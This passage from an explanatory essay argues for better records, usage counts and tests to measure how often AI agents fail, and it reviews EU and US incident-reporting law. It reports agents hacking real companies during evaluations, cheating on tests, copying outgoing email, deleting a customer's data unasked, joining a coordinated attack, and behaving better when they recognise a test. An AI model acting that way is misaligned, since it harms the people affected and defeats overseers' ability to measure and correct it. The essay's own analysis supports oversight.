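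Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. Runs are a better unit than actions here, because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned step may be more likely to take another. The 8% is an average over different models and doesn't describe any one of them. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports seven models. If the runs were split equally, each model would have had about 17, and a model with no unsanctioned actions in those runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

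These figures show how often some models misbehaved when AISI gave the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and set them a hacking task. Few customers do all three, so the figures don't show how often models misbehave in deployment.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber evaluations. By Zvi's account, a misconfigured test environment had given its models open internet access 141,006 times, and in three of those cases they hacked into real companies. That is about 1 in 47,000, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's 8%. But AISI's figure includes failed attempts, Anthropic's counts only successful break-ins, and the tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models are that much safer in its own tests.

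In both sets of tests, it is hard to tell misalignment from misunderstanding. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Willison quotes, calls it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic's models at first assumed their targets were part of the test, and one stopped when it realised they were not. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI found "genie behavior", which suggests an agent that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI could test for misunderstanding by repeating the challenge and telling the agent plainly that the people and organisations are real. If most of the unsanctioned actions disappeared, misunderstanding would be a good explanation for them.

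Trials can also provide a better prior for Bayes' rule. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. In at least half of Sol's attempts, it had noticed the constraint it was breaking. If Sol cheated again in a similar test, an investigator could therefore start with at least even odds that it did so knowingly. Those odds would be a poor prior for a different kind of failure, such as an office assistant misfiling a document.

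### When re-runs mislead

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can behave differently in identical situations. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 re-runs will miss it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has cut the failure rate from 5% to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would need about 460 runs with the change and 460 without.

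A re-run also depends on a complete record of the original situation. The OpenAI agent that wrote code to copy outgoing email did so just after its software had replaced the session history with a summary. An investigator who replayed the session with the full history might never see the behaviour, and could wrongly dismiss it as a fluke.

The model may also recognise the re-run as a test and behave better. An investigator who adds a warning label and sees fewer deletions might then credit the label when the artificial setting was responsible. The best protection is to re-run the original situation alongside every altered one. If the failure doesn't recur in the unaltered re-run, the copy has left out something important, and comparing it with the altered version reveals little. Conversely, an agent that mistakes a real target for a simulated one may do things it would otherwise avoid.

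Sometimes investigators cannot re-run a case because the model is no longer available. Claude Opus 4.6 is still in service, so Anthropic or an outside researcher could re-run the PocketOS case with it. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is unavailable, even though OpenAI has kept a copy. Locking it away was a reasonable safety measure, but it also prevented the most informative experiments. Keeping retired models available for research would help only if investigators had somewhere safe to run the dangerous ones.

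Re-runs are hardest to interpret when agents influence one another. Of 533 agents that were active on the message board before the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Participation had been about 20% until one agent reported a breakthrough and hundreds of others then changed what they were doing, so the agents' decisions aren't 533 separate pieces of evidence about the models. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

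Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If n agents make decisions that have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent agents. With 533 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 10. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.

Re-running one of these agents alone would usefully show what it does without the others, but it wouldn't reproduce the attack. To find out how often such an attack happens, OpenAI would have to repeat the whole test with tens of thousands of agents, and each repeat would count as one observation. If ten repeats produced no attack, the true chance of an attack in each test could still be as high as 26%.

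## What records would make AI failure rates usable?

Repeating a test with tens of thousands of agents is expensive, but customers already run agents in large numbers every day. Those runs could supply failure rates if the companies involved recorded the right facts. The table lists five records needed for a usable rate, with the PocketOS deletion as an example.

| Record | For PocketOS | What is unknown without it |
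|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Claude Opus 4.6, by its full identifier | Whether a new version is worse than the last |
| Deployment configuration | Cursor's instructions and tools, a Railway token with broad access, no confirmation step | Whether the model or its permissions made the difference |
| Exposure and its unit | That month's Opus 4.6 runs in which the agent could delete data | The failure rate |
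| A fixed failure definition | "Deleted data that the user hadn't asked it to delete" | Whether a trend comes from the agents or the definition |
| How someone found the failure | The customer noticed the loss | How many similar failures nobody noticed |

The company has to group its runs by the same categories as its failures, but only the failures need a full description. For the other runs, a monthly count for each version and each main set of permissions would be enough.

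Definitions sometimes have to change as people discover new kinds of failure. A developer can then apply the old and new definitions to the same sample. If 40 of 10,000 runs count as failures under the old definition and 60 under the new one, dividing later rates by 1.5 makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones. This assumes the two definitions differ by the same factor for later models. If the developer has kept old transcripts, it can avoid the assumption by grading them again under the new definition.

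Recording how people found each failure makes it possible to estimate how many they missed. Suppose a developer's monitor finds 60 wrongful deletions and customers report 40, with 24 on both lists. Customers therefore reported 24 of the monitor's 60, or 40%. If they were equally likely to report the deletions that the monitor missed, their 40 reports are 40% of the total:

total = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

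The two lists together contain 76 deletions, so about 24 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if customers and the monitor both tend to detect the most obvious failures.

Reporting systems can capture most incidents of a given type. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

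Records of AI failures would also have to come from several sources, because no single company has all five. Anthropic can count Opus 4.6 runs, Cursor knows the agent's instructions and tools, Railway has a log of the deletion, and PocketOS knows what it lost. If all four used the same identifier for the run, an investigator could combine their records without counting one deletion four times.

### Batch numbers

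Medicine already has a rule for tracing harm to a changing product. Biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies, come from living organisms or cells, so batches sold under the same brand name can differ slightly. *Traceability of Biologics in The Netherlands*, by Klein, Scholl and colleagues, reports that EU member states must ensure that any biological medicine suspected of causing a reaction can be identified by brand name and batch number.

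Compliance is poor. Patient Safety Learning's *Improve brand and batch number recording urge drug safety professionals* (2020) describes British research in which hospital staff recorded batch numbers between 38% and 58% of the time. Only 15% of reports of suspected reactions included one, and the regulator can't use a batch number that the doctor leaves out of the report, even if the hospital has it on file. *The UK BIO-TRAC Study* (Klein, 2020) found that the legislation had not significantly improved traceability, and suggested better recording throughout the supply chain.

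Incomplete records can still reveal a very dangerous version. In the earlier example of a product with 12 versions and 60 reports, one dangerous version accounted for about 32 of the reports. If 15% of the reports named the version, that would be about nine reports, and five of them would name the dangerous one. If all 12 versions were equally safe, the chance that at least one would have five or more of the nine is about 0.5%. But a version only twice as harmful as the others would typically have one or two of the nine, which is no evidence of a problem.

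This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to record each version. If doctors look up the batch number only after hearing about a bad batch, that batch will be over-represented.

Software can log AI versions automatically, so recording them should be easier than copying a number from a vial. But the log may contain only an alias that the developer has since pointed at a different model. A company that buys an agent built on another company's model may also never learn which version the agent used.

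### What the law requires

Few governments require reports of AI failures. Wei and Heim (2026, updated version) count four jurisdictions that had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. None of the EU or US rules in the table requires developers to report exposure.

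| Rule | Who receives the report | Model version required? | Exposure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No | No |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The model, though not explicitly the exact version | No |
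| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No | No |

Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. An incident counts as serious only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so the provider has to judge the cause before deciding whether to report. If the provider wrongly blames something else, the failure may never be counted.

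The Article 73 duty will probably have little effect for some time. The Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The provision setting these dates doesn't name Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems.

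The EU could still ask for better records without changing the law. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on a form for Article 73 reports. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) lists a section for system data, which could include the system's version. The AI Act also requires providers to collect data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance on this by 2 September 2027, including a template for providers' monitoring plans, and could use that template to ask for exposure data.

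Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents but doesn't list what that includes. A voluntary code of practice is more specific. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reports under the code must include the model, the chain of events, and an analysis of the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. Under the code, developers must also report relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as total near misses, and keep their documentation for at least five years. They could therefore have to report how many near misses occurred but not how many times the model was used.

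Even counting incidents from these reports may be hard. The template the Commission published in November 2025 lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal. An analyst might therefore count one incident several times, as can happen with follow-up reports about drugs. Developers may also group similar incidents, so one report could cover several.

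The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If resolving it takes four weeks, the full explanation could arrive 88 days after the incident began. Since releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has usually replaced its newest Opus model in less than 88 days.

The code also asks developers to look for incidents in outside sources. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) mentions media reports, research papers and incident databases. This should reveal more failures, but the total could also rise with publicity. Recording where developers found each incident would help readers detect that effect.

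California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, generally within 15 days. Reports must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders probably won't be able to compare model versions. New York allows only 72 hours. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 also required the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualified, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

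These laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the PocketOS deletion. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. If the deletion had happened in the EU, Anthropic might have had to report it under Article 55 as serious harm to property, depending on how the AI Office interprets "serious". SB 53 wouldn't cover it, since nobody was killed or injured and there was no catastrophic risk. Governments have good reasons to concentrate on the worst incidents, but those are usually too rare to compare across model versions.

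### Confidentiality and privacy

Developers can reasonably object to publishing usage figures, because competitors would learn from each version's monthly runs how well it is selling. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies, but investigators can't know in advance which old failure rates they will need to compare with a future model's.

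Approximate figures would reveal less but still be useful. Rounding a count to two significant figures changes it by less than 5%, which hardly matters to someone looking for a doubled failure rate. Reporting only that a model had between 1 million and 10 million runs would be too vague, because the failure rate could be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer could also wait to publish the figures until a version has been replaced. This would be too late for many of that version's users, but it would help establish how much failure rates usually change between versions.

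Who receives the figures also matters. Wei and Heim describe how the US aviation regulator has NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity, so people have less reason to fear that a report will lead to punishment. They note that a single system rarely succeeds at both learning from failures and punishing those responsible. A similar body for AI could receive detailed usage figures in confidence and publish only the failure rates.

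Privacy is a smaller problem for exposure counts than for the other records, because a developer can add one to a counter and delete the conversation. Deployment configurations are more revealing. If only one customer uses a particular combination of tools, publishing the failure rate for that combination reveals that customer's failure rate. Statisticians often withhold figures for very small groups, but doing so here could hide the unusual configuration that caused a failure. It would be better to let vetted investigators see configuration records than to publish them.

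There is a strong case for AI developers to disclose roughly how much their systems are used. California already requires competing self-driving car companies to report their miles. Without usage figures, people have to judge developers by incident counts, which make popular products and developers that search hard for failures seem worse.

### Keeping retired models

Good records can show that a failure became more common, but finding out why may require re-running a model that its developer has retired. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders may still be unable to use a preserved model, and Anthropic said that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

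Storing a model is cheap compared with keeping it ready to run. A model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it could require at least 20 specialised chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip costs $3 an hour, keeping the model available all year would cost about $530,000, while a two-day experiment would cost about $2,900. Cost is therefore a weaker objection to occasional re-runs than to permanent availability.

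The security objection is harder to answer, because someone could steal a preserved model or use it for attacks that newer safeguards would block. For safety reasons, OpenAI encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. One compromise is a secure facility where outside investigators propose experiments and see the results but never receive the weights. The facility would still take staff time and would need to prevent the agents from reaching real targets.

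The model alone may not be enough to reproduce a failure, which can also require the original instructions, tools and software. Article 73 requires a provider investigating a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. But it doesn't explicitly require the provider to preserve the original system after informing them.

Models with publicly available weights avoid some of these problems. Anyone with a copy of such a model can keep re-running it after the developer moves on to newer models, although they can't reconstruct how other people deployed it.

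### The same tests for every version

Developers could also run a fixed set of test situations on every version. The exposure, deployment configuration and failure definition would stay the same, so a difference in failure rates between versions could only come from the model or from chance.

Testing both versions in the same situations also makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose that in 1,000 situations, the old version fails in 50 and the new one fails in 30, including 20 where both fail. Then only the old version fails in 30 situations, and only the new one fails in 10. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. If each version were tested in a separate set of 1,000 situations, chance would produce a difference at least as large as 50 versus 30 failures about 2% of the time.

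The tests could help update an old failure rate, although they wouldn't measure how often a model fails in real use. If the old version failed in 2 of every 100,000 real runs, the estimate for the new one would be about 1.2 (2 × 30/50), assuming real failures drop by the same proportion as test failures.

A fixed set of test situations becomes less reliable once developers train models on it. Keeping the situations secret helps only for a while, because outsiders who test a model through the developer's service have to send the situations to the developer. Testers could replace some situations each time and check whether models do suspiciously well on the older ones. They would also need to run the new situations on old models, since otherwise a higher failure rate might just mean the new situations are harder. Developers could make this possible by keeping retired models available.

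Models may also recognise the tests. Suppose two versions both fail in 1% of ordinary runs but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 1% of the tests and the new one recognises half, their measured failure rates will be 0.99% and 0.5%. The new version will seem about twice as safe, even though both fail equally often in ordinary use. Testers can exclude runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

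### Replacing models more slowly

Developers could instead keep each version in use for longer. This would give everyone more time to record failures, but known faults would continue to harm users. Suppose a product runs 100,000 times a day and fails in 2 of those runs, and a new version would halve that rate. Delaying the new version by six weeks would cause about 42 additional failures.

A developer could get much of the benefit with less harm by leaving a random fifth of users on the old version for those six weeks, which would cause about eight additional failures. Of about 50 failures in total, about 17 would come from the old version. If both versions were equally safe, the old version would account for only about ten, and chance would produce 17 or more about 1.4% of the time. Because the developer chose the users at random, differences between the two groups' tasks and permissions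 would also be unlikely to explain the result.

AI incident reports lack this kind of comparison group, which drug trials have. It works when failures are common enough to produce dozens of cases and the developer doesn't yet know which version is safer. It would be hard to justify leaving some customers exposed to a known fault that could destroy their data just to collect evidence. The developer should fix such a fault at once and record the date and the exact change, so that later analysts don't combine failures from before and after the fix.
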